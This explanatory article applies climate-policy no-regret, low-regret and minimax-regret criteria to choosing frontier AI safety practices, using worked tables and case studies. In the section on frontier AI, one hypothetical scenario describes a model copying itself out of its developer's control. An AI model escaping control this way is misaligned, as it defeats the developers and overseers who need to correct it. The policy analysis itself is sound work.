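# No-regret and low-regret criteria for adopting AI safety practices

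## What no-regret and low-regret mean

No-regret and low-regret criteria are rules for choosing measures against a risk when people cannot agree on how large the risk is. A no-regret measure has benefits that exceed its full costs in every plausible future, including one where the feared risk is small. A low-regret measure may lose a little in some futures but gains much in others. Climate planners developed these rules from the end of the 1980s, first for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and later for coping with floods, heat and drought. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the lawmakers who regulate them also have to choose safety practices while experts disagree about how likely severe harm is.

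### Choosing without agreed odds

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must decide whether to publish their safety rules, log their incidents or let outsiders test a model before release, and legislatures must decide whether to make any of these practices compulsory. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, both would multiply the harm a practice averts by the probability of that harm, then compare the result with the cost of the practice. But the probability of severe harm from AI, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, is hard to estimate because there is no long record of past cases. Informed people's estimates range from negligible to alarming.

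Economists call this deep uncertainty. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012), a World Bank paper on infrastructure, defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces shape the future, how likely the possible values of key variables are, or how to value the outcomes. It gives the example of an engineer planning waterworks in Ghana, where one climate model projects 20% more rain by the end of the century and another projects 30% less. Averaging the projections does not solve the problem. Over India, half of the models project more rain and half project less, so the average shows no change, an outcome that neither group of models projects. A lawmaker who split the difference between people who fear catastrophe from AI and people who fear nothing would likewise prepare for a moderate harm that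 hardly anyone predicts.

Planners who cannot predict the future can look for measures that do well whichever future comes. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (Hallegatte, 2009) examines several ways of doing so. Planners can choose no-regret strategies, which yield benefits even if the climate stays as it is. They can also favour reversible options, build in safety margins, prefer soft measures such as long-term planning, or shorten the period over which a decision binds them.

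### From a speech to a definition

On 30 January 1989 James Baker, the new US Secretary of State, spoke in Washington to delegates of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, he told them that the world probably could not safely wait until scientists had resolved every uncertainty. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a 1995 history of the climate negotiations by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, quotes his recommendation that governments begin with "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change". Baker named energy efficiency, reforestation and cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, which were also destroying the ozone layer. Energy efficiency, for example, would reduce American dependence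 on foreign oil whatever happened to the climate.

This position soon became known as "no regrets". *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991), published in *Foreign Policy* while Gray was White House counsel, set out the Bush administration's international proposals. Hecht and Tirpak recount that in the treaty talks the United States held that governments should adopt policies "useful in their own right", and that it refused binding targets and timetables for emissions. The administration was in effect using the criterion as a ceiling, committing to little beyond policies that were worthwhile anyway. On the day of Baker's speech, Bert Bolin, the chairman of the IPCC, had already told the Los Angeles Times that better efficiency was critically important but would not be enough, since fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy.

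That dispute matters for AI because the definition of a no-regret measure leaves open whether such measures are a starting point or a limit. A safety practice that fails the test may still be worth adopting, but its defenders then have to argue that the risk is real, an argument everyone can postpone when a measure is no-regret.

The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a passage in the panel's 2001 assessment, defines the idea in economic terms. A no-regrets option is a way of reducing emissions whose other benefits, direct and indirect, are large enough to offset the cost of carrying it out, so its net cost is negative. By convention, this calculation excludes the benefit of avoided climate damage.

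The omission is deliberate, because it allows some measures to be judged without knowing how much climate damage they would prevent. Let C be the full cost of a measure, B its side benefits, and D the climate damage it prevents, which varies between futures. The net benefit in each future is B + D − C. If B alone exceeds C and D is never negative, the net benefit is positive in every future, whatever the value of D. This reasoning holds only if B and C are the same in every future. That is roughly true for an efficient boiler, but it may not be for a reservoir, since a wetter climate can leave it half useless and a drier one can make it indispensable.

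Planners who work on adaptation, meaning adjustment to a changing climate, therefore need to test options against a range of plausible futures. *Ecosystem based Adaptation* (2014), from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), quotes the World Bank's version of this test, which covers options that make sense in every plausible future, even one without man-made climate change. British planners had taken up the idea early. The Center for Science and Technology Policy Research's *Ogmius Newsletter* (2003) describes it as central to the risk framework that Willows and Connell published that year. The usual example is mending a leaking water main, which saves water whether the future is wet or dry and also makes a drought less severe in a dry one.

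Some definitions are looser. In a project in Nepal, Peru and Uganda, IUCN and two United Nations agencies counted as no-regret any community measure that does not worsen vulnerability to climate change, or that increases the capacity to adapt. This definition leaves out cost, so an expensive measure with a slight benefit would qualify, and a ministry could hardly use it to reject anything. Applied to AI, the same definition would admit almost every proposed safety practice.

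### Low-regret, win-win, and the case of the sea wall

The UK Climate Impacts Programme's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) describes low-regret options as measures with relatively low costs whose benefits may be relatively large but come mainly if the projected climate change happens. One example it gives is extra drainage capacity in a new development. Hallegatte and colleagues report in the 2012 paper that Copenhagen's water managers size new drains for 70% more runoff than the city now has, partly for population growth and partly for heavier rain. If the rain never comes, the city will have paid for some pipe it did not need, but enlarging the system later would be difficult and expensive. Unlike the case for mending a leak, the case for the bigger pipe depends on what happens in the future, but only slightly, because little money would be wasted.

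Win-win measures reduce a given risk and also serve another social, environmental or economic goal. A green roof, for example, cools a building, slows rain runoff and adds planted space to a city. A measure can be win-win even if its combined benefits don't justify its cost, so a green roof could still be a poor investment on a particular building. Proposals for AI safety practices often list side benefits, such as customer trust or better engineering. Without a comparison of benefits and costs, such a list shows at most that a practice is win-win.

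People who accept the strict definition can still classify the same measure differently. Hallegatte and colleagues count sea walls as no-regret measures in many coastal cities, because storm surges at today's sea level would already justify the expense and a higher sea would only add to the benefit. Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* uses nearly the same definition, benefits above costs in every plausible future, but also requires that the measure not lock in future choices. A hard sea defence can encourage people to build behind it, which exposes more homes and businesses to any flood that overtops the wall and may increase the danger the wall was meant to reduce.

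The IPCC had noticed this possibility in 2001. It described a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy would not, in hindsight, have ruled out even better outcomes, and noted that the literature on emission cuts had not adopted it. *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a ClimateXChange note for the Scottish Government, also excludes measures that force hard trade-offs with other policy objectives. A wall that destroyed a beach the town's tourism depends on could fail this condition even if nobody ever built behind it.

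So the wall is no-regret for an analyst who counts the damage it avoids over its lifetime and assumes the town stays as it is, but doubtful for one who accounts for how the town responds to the wall. The second analyst has the stronger case, because the town's response changes the coast more than the structure itself does. The example also shows that the term "no-regret" is too strong. In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best available choice would have yielded there. A measure can be better than doing nothing in every future and still leave such a gap if a better option was available.

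### Why a free gain needs a failure somewhere

Economists have long been suspicious of measures that cost less than nothing. The IPCC used a production frontier to explain the dispute over whether such measures exist. The frontier marks the largest emission reduction an economy could achieve at a given time for each level of ordinary output. No-regret options do not exist for an economy on the frontier, because any further cut in emissions takes workers, machines or materials from something else and output falls.

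If the economy is instead inside the frontier, it is wasting something and can increase output, emission reduction or both without reducing either. These changes are the no-regret options. Whether any exist depends on where the economy starts, which analysts have tended to assume. Bottom-up studies, which examine particular sectors and technologies, mostly assume an economy inside the frontier and often find savings. Top-down models start from an efficient economy, so cutting emissions in them always has a positive cost.

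This was in dispute while governments were negotiating the climate treaty. Hecht and Tirpak recall that most European analyses used simple models that showed substantial savings over the life of efficient equipment, while policy makers in Washington gave great weight to macroeconomic studies of the possible costs. Some of the disagreement was probably about how much waste already existed.

A no-regret measure requires more than waste. Markets or institutions must be failing in some way, for instance because buyers lack information, prices are misleading or regulation is inadequate. There must also be a policy that corrects the failure for less than the correction is worth, and someone must decide to apply it. The IPCC therefore called the failure "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition". For example, a water company that pays almost nothing for the water it draws has little reason to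 fix leaking pipes, which is a pricing failure. But if finding the leaks means digging up half the city, correcting that failure would cost more than it is worth.

The frontier is uncertain. It shifts with technology and the distribution of resources, and drawing it requires adding unlike goods together at market prices, which reflect people's preferences. It is even harder to draw for AI because the technology changes within months and safety itself has no market price.

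In the AI version of the no-regret idea, safety takes the place of emission reduction and AI products take the place of ordinary output. This raises the awkward question of why a developer would not already have adopted a safety practice that pays for itself.

A practice described as no-regret may remain unadopted because its advocates miscalculated, leaving out staff time, a later release date or the legal exposure that a written record creates. Climate analysts made similar omissions. According to the IPCC, most costing studies did not include all the external and implementation costs of the strategies they examined. Alternatively, the calculation may be right but something prevents adoption. For climate measures, IUCN lists the usual obstacles as shortage of money or technology, lack of information and transaction costs, and institutional or legal constraints. UKCIP adds short planning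 horizons and a lack of in-house expertise. Each has a plausible counterpart in an AI company. A safety team cannot easily show its managers that it prevented an accident, and a company racing a rival to release may put little weight on a saving that arrives in two years. These counterparts remain only plausible until someone documents them for a given practice, and anyone who calls a practice no-regret should be able to name the obstacle that has prevented its adoption.

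### Whose costs count

Often a practice has a net benefit, but the benefit goes to someone other than whoever adopts it. *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* (Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, 2011) distinguishes a private cost-benefit analysis, which is used to find the greatest net benefit to whoever conducts it, from a public one, which is used to find the greatest net benefit to society.

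Suppose a practice costs a developer 10 and saves it 4 in repairs, while users and other developers, who learn from its mistakes, gain 12. The developer loses 6 and society as a whole gains 6. If those figures held in every future, the practice would be no-regret for society, but the developer would still have a financial reason to refuse it. A practice can also benefit a developer at society's expense. A compulsory test might cost a large developer 2 and bring it 5 in business from smaller rivals, who lose 8. The large developer gains 3 and may well lobby for the rule, though society as a whole loses 5.

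The IPCC concluded that no-regrets climate options will go unused unless policy can "narrow the gap" between private and social costs, because private agents respond to the costs they face themselves. In AI, policies that could narrow this gap include a legal duty, a subsidy and liability for harm. An analyst who calls a practice no-regret therefore has to say whose costs and benefits were counted. If the practice has a net benefit for the developer, information or persuasion may be enough to get it adopted. If only society comes out ahead, a voluntary promise is a weak instrument, because the company has a standing reason to let it lapse.

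### Two ideas that are easily confused with it

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat. IUCN treats no-regret actions as a continuation of this principle. Both support acting under uncertainty, but they differ in what justifies the action. Precaution allows a government to spend money because of the threat itself, before there is proof, whereas a no-regret measure must be worth doing even if the threat never materialises. A long halt to the training of new models could be a precautionary measure, but it would be a no-regret measure only if it were worth doing even in a world where the models would have been harmless.

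In computer science, "no-regret" has a different meaning. A no-regret learning algorithm makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, with feedback on the results. As the rounds accumulate, its average shortfall per round against the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero. The usual guarantees assume a limit on the loss in any round. A government deciding how to prevent a catastrophe cannot assume that it will have many rounds or that the loss in any of them is limited, so theorems about these algorithms do not support adopting a safety practice described as "no-regret".

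### Three questions for every practice

The first question about an AI safety practice is whether it would be worthwhile in the small-risk future, where severe AI risks turn out to be minor. This future corresponds to "no climate change" in the adaptation planners' test. Supporters must therefore point to ordinary gains, such as fewer outages or less fraud, and a sceptic about catastrophe can take part in the calculation without conceding anything. For a low-regret practice, the answer may be no, provided that the loss is small and the gain in a more dangerous future is large.

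The full cost of a practice is the money, staff time, delay and harmful side effects it involves, whoever bears them. Side effects are the easiest to miss. Air conditioning protects people from heat, but Hallegatte and colleagues point out in the 2011 paper that it often works against a government's aims for energy use and emissions. A rule requiring developers to report every fault might similarly lead their engineers to stop writing faults down.

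The remaining question is whether the practice closes off better options. Hallegatte and colleagues compare two answers a town can give a builder who wants to develop land that may flood. Refusal has a known short-term cost, but the town can reverse it almost overnight if the land proves safe. Permission brings immediate benefits, but if the land proves dangerous, the town must choose between retreat and protection, either of which may be difficult and expensive. A statute that names one test for AI models risks a similar kind of lock-in, since companies may keep building their procedures around that test after it no longer suits the models. A duty to keep incident records is easier to revise, and the records may help lawmakers write a better rule.

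## How regret and robustness are calculated

To call a measure no-regret, a planner only has to show that it beats doing nothing. Choosing between several measures is harder, because the planner has to compare them all in every future and then decide how to weigh a poor result in one future against a good result in another. Statisticians and economists have proposed rules for this since about 1950, and a small table is enough to show how the main ones work and where they fail.

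### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a frontier developer can choose only one of four options: do nothing, keep an incident log (a record of faults and near misses), test each model before release and accept the delay, or halt the training of new models for a long time. Each number is the net benefit to society in one future compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units and after subtracting all costs. A real developer could both keep a log and test, and an analyst would then add that combination as a fifth option.

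| Option | Small risk | Moderate risk | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident log | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Testing with delay | −4 | 10 | 40 |
| Long halt | −30 | −15 | 100 |

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. All three of the log's figures are above zero, so it dominates doing nothing and is a no-regret measure. Testing loses 4 if the risk is small but gains 10 or 40 otherwise, so it is low-regret. The halt loses heavily in two of the three futures.

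Dominance requires no probabilities, but it rarely rules out many options. In this table it rules out only doing nothing, because none of the other three options beats another in every future. Manski's lecture *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* traces this two-step method to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended discarding dominated options and then applying another criterion. Manski, an economist, thinks there are reasonable ways to take the second step but no optimal one.

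One reasonable way uses regret. Let N(a, s) be the net benefit of option a in future s. The regret of that option in that future is

R(a, s) = [highest N in future s among all the options] − N(a, s)

In the severe future, the halt yields 100 and the log yields 8, so a developer who had chosen the log would have a regret of 92. Repeating this subtraction for every cell gives a second table of regrets.

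| Option | Small risk | Moderate risk | Severe risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Incident log | 0 | 4 | 92 | 92 |
| Testing with delay | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Long halt | 31 | 25 | 0 | 31 |

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the halt, with a largest regret of 31. The log is the only no-regret measure in the table, yet its largest regret is 92, only slightly lower than that of doing nothing.

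### Why Savage preferred regret

Savage was arguing against maximin, an older rule under which a planner picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He called it "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it could make evidence useless. In an example from Manski's lecture, a health planner knows how often an existing treatment succeeds and runs a trial of a new one. If the new treatment could conceivably be worse, a planner who follows maximin keeps the old one, however well the new one performs in the trial. A planner who follows minimax regret does roughly what most people would do and adopts whichever treatment has the better success rate.

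Another advantage of regret is that it stays the same when the table leaves out harm that would occur under every option. Maximin applied to the figures above picks the log, whose worst result is a gain of 1. But those figures are differences from doing nothing, so they leave out the damage that a severe future would do anyway. If that damage were 500, including it would make the totals in the severe column range from −500 for doing nothing to −400 for the halt, and maximin would pick the halt instead. The regrets would not change, because subtracting 500 from every entry in a column doesn't change the differences between them.

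Minimax regret is now a mainstream tool in economic theory. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for choosing policies, says that theorists of policy choice have used minimax more than any other approach since a 2004 paper by Manski, usually to limit regret. It also interprets worst-case regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for choosing wrongly.

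### Three ways to change the answer

The halt wins under minimax regret because of the severe-future column alone. A planner maximizing expected value would prefer the halt to testing only if the severe future had a probability of about 30% or more. Minimax regret does not take probabilities into account, so the halt still wins even if everyone agrees that the chance is 1%, as long as the table includes the severe future.

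If they leave out the third column, the largest regrets become 10 for doing nothing, 4 for the log, 5 for testing and 31 for the halt, so the log is the best choice under the rule. The rule is designed for people who cannot agree on probabilities, but they can still disagree about which futures to include. Someone who regards AI catastrophe as science fiction will want to delete the third column, and someone who fears it will insist on keeping it. They cannot compromise on a probability such as 5%, because the column must be either included or left out.

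In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components, because researchers disagree about how warming harms the economy and how population, income and emissions will grow. They found the best path of emission cuts for each model, then calculated how each path would perform under every model. The path that minimax regret selects reaches zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the path that performs best when all models have equal weight.

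In the study, paths that emitted about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than the best path for the model that turned out to be true had, on average, about four times the regret of paths that emitted 500 billion tonnes less. Their largest regret was about fifteen times as great. The highest figures came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, and economists still dispute whether it does. Those models correspond to the severe column in the invented table.

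Fear of the worst case does not fully explain the result. When Rennels and colleagues ranked the paths by average regret, the top path again reached zero in 2050. If regret is a plain difference and every future counts equally, the option with the lowest average regret also has the highest average benefit, because the best available result in each future is the same whichever option is being judged. Some of the thirty-year gap must therefore arise because of how the study measured regret, or because the equal-weight path was not among the 100 candidates.

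The result depends on the list of options as well as the list of futures. Suppose the table with two futures also included a licensing scheme worth −20 if the risk is small and 14 if it is moderate. A planner using this rule would reject the scheme, since its largest regret is 21. But it raises the best available result under moderate risk from 10 to 14, so the log's largest regret rises from 4 to 8 while testing's stays at 5, and the planner now chooses testing. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954: whether a planner prefers the log to testing should not depend on a third option that the planner is going to reject. This is a practical problem in a legislature, because a lobbyist could change the choice by having a bill introduced that no one intends to pass.

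The formula also doesn't specify how long an option stays on the list. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that in a sequence of decisions, a planner has to decide whether missed opportunities still count. Suppose the licensing scheme was possible last year but isn't now. If the developer still measures regret against it, testing wins; otherwise, the log does.

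Suppose the log's true cost is 2 higher than first estimated because the estimate left out some engineers' time. The log's figures fall to −1, 4 and 6. It is no longer no-regret, because it now loses a little if the risk is small. It also no longer ranks first in the two-future table, where its largest regret is 6, against 4 for testing. In the full table, the halt still ranks first. The no-regret label is fragile when a measure qualifies by only 1, and for most AI safety practices an error of that size in the cost estimate would be easy to make. Anyone who applies the label should therefore also report the margin.

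### Robust Decision Making

Minimax regret reduces each option to one number and treats the options as fixed. Around 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), which uses the whole table to improve the options. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best plan.

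The people with a stake in the decision first agree on their goals, the plans they are considering, the quantities they are unsure of and what would count as failure. Analysts then build a computer model that calculates results from assumptions, and run it hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions. Each run adds a column to a table like the one above.

There are usually too many combinations to run them all. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of the method, describe how Robalino and Lempert dealt with this in an early study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. They used a search algorithm to select 1,611 combinations to represent the whole range. They then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and scored each policy by its regret. Finally, they searched the full range for counterexamples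 to their recommendation.

Once the runs are complete, analysts use statistics to find the conditions that separate the failures from the successes, a step RAND calls scenario discovery. Planners then revise the plan based on these conditions, test the new version in the same futures, and weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. They repeat the cycle until they have a plan they are willing to adopt.

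RAND did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan would have met growing demand by increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and it did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030, each with different assumptions about the climate, the economy, and the agency's success in carrying out the plan. The agency counted the plan as failing wherever total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

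Three of the six uncertain quantities together explained the plan's failures: rainfall was at least 10% lower, the share of rain that seeps into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. If any one of these conditions was absent, the plan generally did well. Managers therefore needed to watch for this combination and have a response ready, without having to predict the climate in general.

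RAND then tested the same plan with a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had passed a set limit. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30, though the agency's initial actions were the same. The agency eventually chose the adaptive version with extra recycling and storage of water from wet years, which failed in 25 cases. According to Lempert and colleagues, even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported it.

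The cases are a spread of assumptions, and nobody had estimated how likely each one was, so failing in 120 of 200 cases does not mean a plan has a 60% chance of failing. RAND also lacked good cost data for the alternatives, so it ranked them by how difficult they would be to carry out. The study could therefore show that the revised plan failed in fewer cases, but not that every addition was worth its cost, which a no-regret claim would require. The account comes from the organisation that developed the method.

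RDM can also reveal an unnoticed assumption that determines the answer. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners afterwards. The official estimates were based on a value of zero for the second, but at almost any other level the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

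The same kind of question is useful for the invented table. People may argue indefinitely over whether severe AI risk is real, but they can work out that someone would prefer a halt over testing only if they put the chance of severe risk at about 30% or more. They can then consider whether they believe the chance is that high.

### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

At the end of the cycle, RDM analysts usually recommend choosing a plan by robust satisficing, which means preferring the option that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of futures. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing something good enough. RAND's researchers commonly define an acceptable result as one with small regret, and let the decision maker decide how small.

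If a regret of 5 or less is acceptable in the invented table, the log and testing each pass in two futures, while doing nothing and the halt each pass in one. The log and testing therefore tie for first, and the minimax regret choice ties for last.

Mogensen and Thorstad find the rule attractive mainly because a plan that maximises expected value on a best guess of the probabilities may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. The philosopher John Broome has advised using the best-guess approach for climate policy. Mogensen and Thorstad also object to rules that consider only the most extreme probabilities. Minimax regret is open to a similar objection, since one column in the table outweighs the other two.

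Mogensen and Thorstad do not think RDM's track record can justify the rule. RDM is young, and many of the policies it has informed will play out over decades, so there is little evidence that people who use it decide better. Evidence that prediction-based planning fails would not help much, because it would support any alternative to such planning equally well. In RAND's own literature, Lempert (2019) partly concedes this by listing more extensive evaluation of the method's effectiveness among the remaining tasks in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*. The justification must therefore come from arguments in principle, several of which Mogensen and Thorstad examine.

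The most serious concerns hidden probabilities. To say that an option does well in more futures than another, a planner has to count futures, and counting treats each one as equally weighty. That looks very like giving them equal probabilities, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. The worked example shows how much can depend on this. If an analyst splits the severe future into three, one for engineered disease, one for cyberattack and one for loss of control over AI systems, with the same figures in each, the halt passes in three futures out of five. The log and testing still pass in two, so the halt wins. Nothing about the world has changed, only the number of columns. (Minimax regret does not have this particular defect, because copying a column leaves the largest regret where it was.)

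Mogensen and Thorstad suggest, in defence of the rule, that a planner could count sets of probabilities instead of futures and favour the option that does acceptably on more of them. If the evidence is too thin to make any one set correct, the sets are not rival candidates for the truth, so a count of them is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. Analysts who count futures directly, as most RDM studies do, cannot use this defence, because exactly one future will come about. For those studies the objection seems to hold, and the practical remedy is to report how the ranking changes under different ways of dividing the futures.

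Another objection is that a planner who accepts anything good enough might choose a climate policy even though another would cut emissions further, or cost less, in every plausible future. Simon's defence of satisficing does not apply here, because he was describing a search in which options turn up one at a time and looking further takes effort, whereas RDM analysts compare plans they already have. Planners can avoid the problem by treating an acceptable result as a minimum requirement and then removing any option that another one dominates.

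Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why one should count acceptable results instead of best results. Each set of probabilities is a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each voter names one favourite, the mix wins. But if there are two versions of the mix, one with a larger subsidy, and the 60% split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40%, although most voters prefer a mix. If voters can instead approve of every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one mix will also approve of the other, so offering two versions doesn't hurt either one. This matters for policy because an analyst can divide any measure into any number of versions.

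The analogy also counts against the usual definition of "acceptable" as regret below a threshold. Regret depends on the other options, so this definition brings back Chernoff's problem. In the two-future table, the log and testing both stay within a regret limit of 5 in both futures. If the licensing scheme is added, the log exceeds the limit in the moderate future. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold that does not depend on which options are available. RAND's researchers have defended regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in retrospect, but Mogensen and Thorstad give that less weight, particularly when the danger is a global catastrophe. For example, a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented would involve zero regret even if it ended life on Earth.

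Applying a fixed threshold requires total outcomes, including the harm that happens anyway. Suppose the severe future does 120 units of damage if nobody acts, and anything worse than −100 counts as catastrophe. Doing nothing ends at −120 and the log at −112, so both fail. Testing ends at −80 and the halt at −20, so both pass. Adding another option would not change these results, but the planner still needs another criterion to choose between testing and the halt. Mogensen and Thorstad likewise strengthen the case for the rule without establishing it, because a voting method that needs no threshold might be better.

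### What researchers have tried for frontier AI

Water and climate planners have long used these methods, but AI companies have almost never used them. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review each stage of risk management for the most capable models. They discuss RDM alongside cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods that weigh several criteria, and conclude that the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI "remains largely untested". They list the choice of a decision method, for cases such as whether to release a model, among the field's unsolved problems. They are more negative about cost-benefit analysis, which they consider a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

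Regret is hard to calculate partly because AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards, rather than on failure rates. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to act, but not to estimate how much harm the action would prevent in a given future, which it would need to know to fill in a regret table.

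RDM also needs a model that turns assumptions into results. A water agency has one because engineers understand reasonably well how rainfall becomes supply. There is no comparable model of how a chatbot's knowledge of biology could lead to an epidemic, and running a poor model many times would not correct its errors. Cybersecurity is probably the most promising place to start. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how much AI assistance changes each one and combines the estimates into an overall risk figure. Researchers have applied it to nine types of cyber risk. An analyst could vary those estimates over wide ranges and look for the combinations in which a given safeguard fails, as RAND did with rainfall.

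Others have borrowed the approach without the simulations. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and say too little about what happens when prevention fails. His example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. He proposes a public register of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority in charge would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

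The register would be a stress test in RDM's sense, but it would rely on written plans and expert judgement. It is a proposal, and the size of its drawbacks is uncertain. Mengesha notes that working out credible triggers takes substantial investment, that false alarms erode credibility, and that companies resist commitments that limit their freedom to act. Someone would have to weigh these drawbacks against the register's benefits in a future where the risk is small before calling it no-regret.

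*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises American agencies to prepare for a range of AI futures, including ones with very fast progress, instead of relying on one forecast. It recommends observable triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would serve the same purpose as the water agency's five-yearly check. The paper also argues that planning for the more inconvenient futures often produces tools that are useful in milder ones. This amounts to calling such preparation low-regret, which is true only if it costs so little that an agency could accept the loss if it proved unnecessary.

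*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has now brought minimax regret itself to AI safety, applying it to the share of computing power that a developer sets aside for safety research. Such a calculation shows which commitment is best under the model's assumptions, but there is little evidence that using one would improve developers' decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad found just as little evidence that RDM in general improves decisions.

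## How no-regret measures fared in climate policy

A regret table is useful only if its figures are accurate, and AI safety practices are too new for anyone to have compared many forecasts with results. Climate policy has a longer record. James Baker included energy efficiency in his 1989 list of justified steps, and home insulation became a standard example of a no-regret measure, because a household that burns less fuel saves money whatever happens to the climate. Economists have since measured how much insulation saves.

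### Insulating homes in Michigan

Engineers routinely projected that insulation and better furnaces would repay their cost through lower energy bills alone, but households bought much less of both than the projections implied they should. Economists call this shortfall the energy efficiency gap, and for three decades they attributed it mostly to obstacles such as poor information, lack of credit and short-sightedness. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested another explanation, that the investments return less than engineers think.

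The Weatherization Assistance Program, a US federal programme, has improved the homes of more than 7 million low-income households since 1976, free of charge. An auditor visits each home and enters its details into a computer program, which predicts the savings from each possible improvement. The programme pays only for improvements predicted to save at least a dollar for every dollar spent on labour and materials. Everything it installed had therefore passed something close to a no-regret test, based on predicted savings.

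The researchers could not refuse help to eligible households, so they randomised encouragement to apply. From 34,161 Michigan households they picked about a quarter at random and hired a canvassing firm to recruit them. The firm made almost 7,000 home visits, more than 32,000 phone calls (most of them automated) and 2,700 follow-up appointments. Its staff filled in forms with applicants and drove some of them to the agency's office. The other households could apply on their own. The researchers then compared the two groups' energy bills, using the records they found for about 28,900 of the homes.

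Few households accepted the improvements, although the work was worth around $5,000 per home and cost the occupants nothing. The campaign raised participation from less than 1% to about 6%. It cost $55 for each household it targeted, but more than $1,000 for each home where the work was completed, or over a fifth of the cost of the work.

The campaign raised participation by only about five percentage points, so the researchers had to scale up the difference in energy use between the groups. A 20% saving in each of the additional improved homes produces a gap of about 1% between the group averages, and dividing that gap by the five-point difference in participation recovers the 20%. The method assumes that the campaign did not affect energy use in other ways, such as by reminding people to turn the heating down. Fowlie and colleagues found no such effect among encouraged households that never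 had the work done.

The improved homes did use about 20% less energy. That was less than a third of what the software had predicted.

| Per home, over an assumed 16-year life | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved each year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Saving on bills each year | $653 | $233 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | 11.9% | −2.3% |
| Annual return to society, counting avoided pollution | 3.1% | −7.8% |

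The work cost $4,585 per home on average. At a 6% discount rate, 16 years of savings were worth $2,349, about half the cost. Under the most generous assumptions tested, a 20-year life and a 3% discount rate, the savings covered only three quarters of the cost.

The return to society was negative and worse than the household's would have been, even with the climate benefit included. Part of a household's saving is a transfer, because retail energy prices include a charge for pipes and wires that the utility recovers from its other customers when one household uses less gas. The researchers valued avoided climate damage, which no-regret calculations normally leave out, at $38 per ton of carbon dioxide, but cutting emissions this way cost about $200 per ton.

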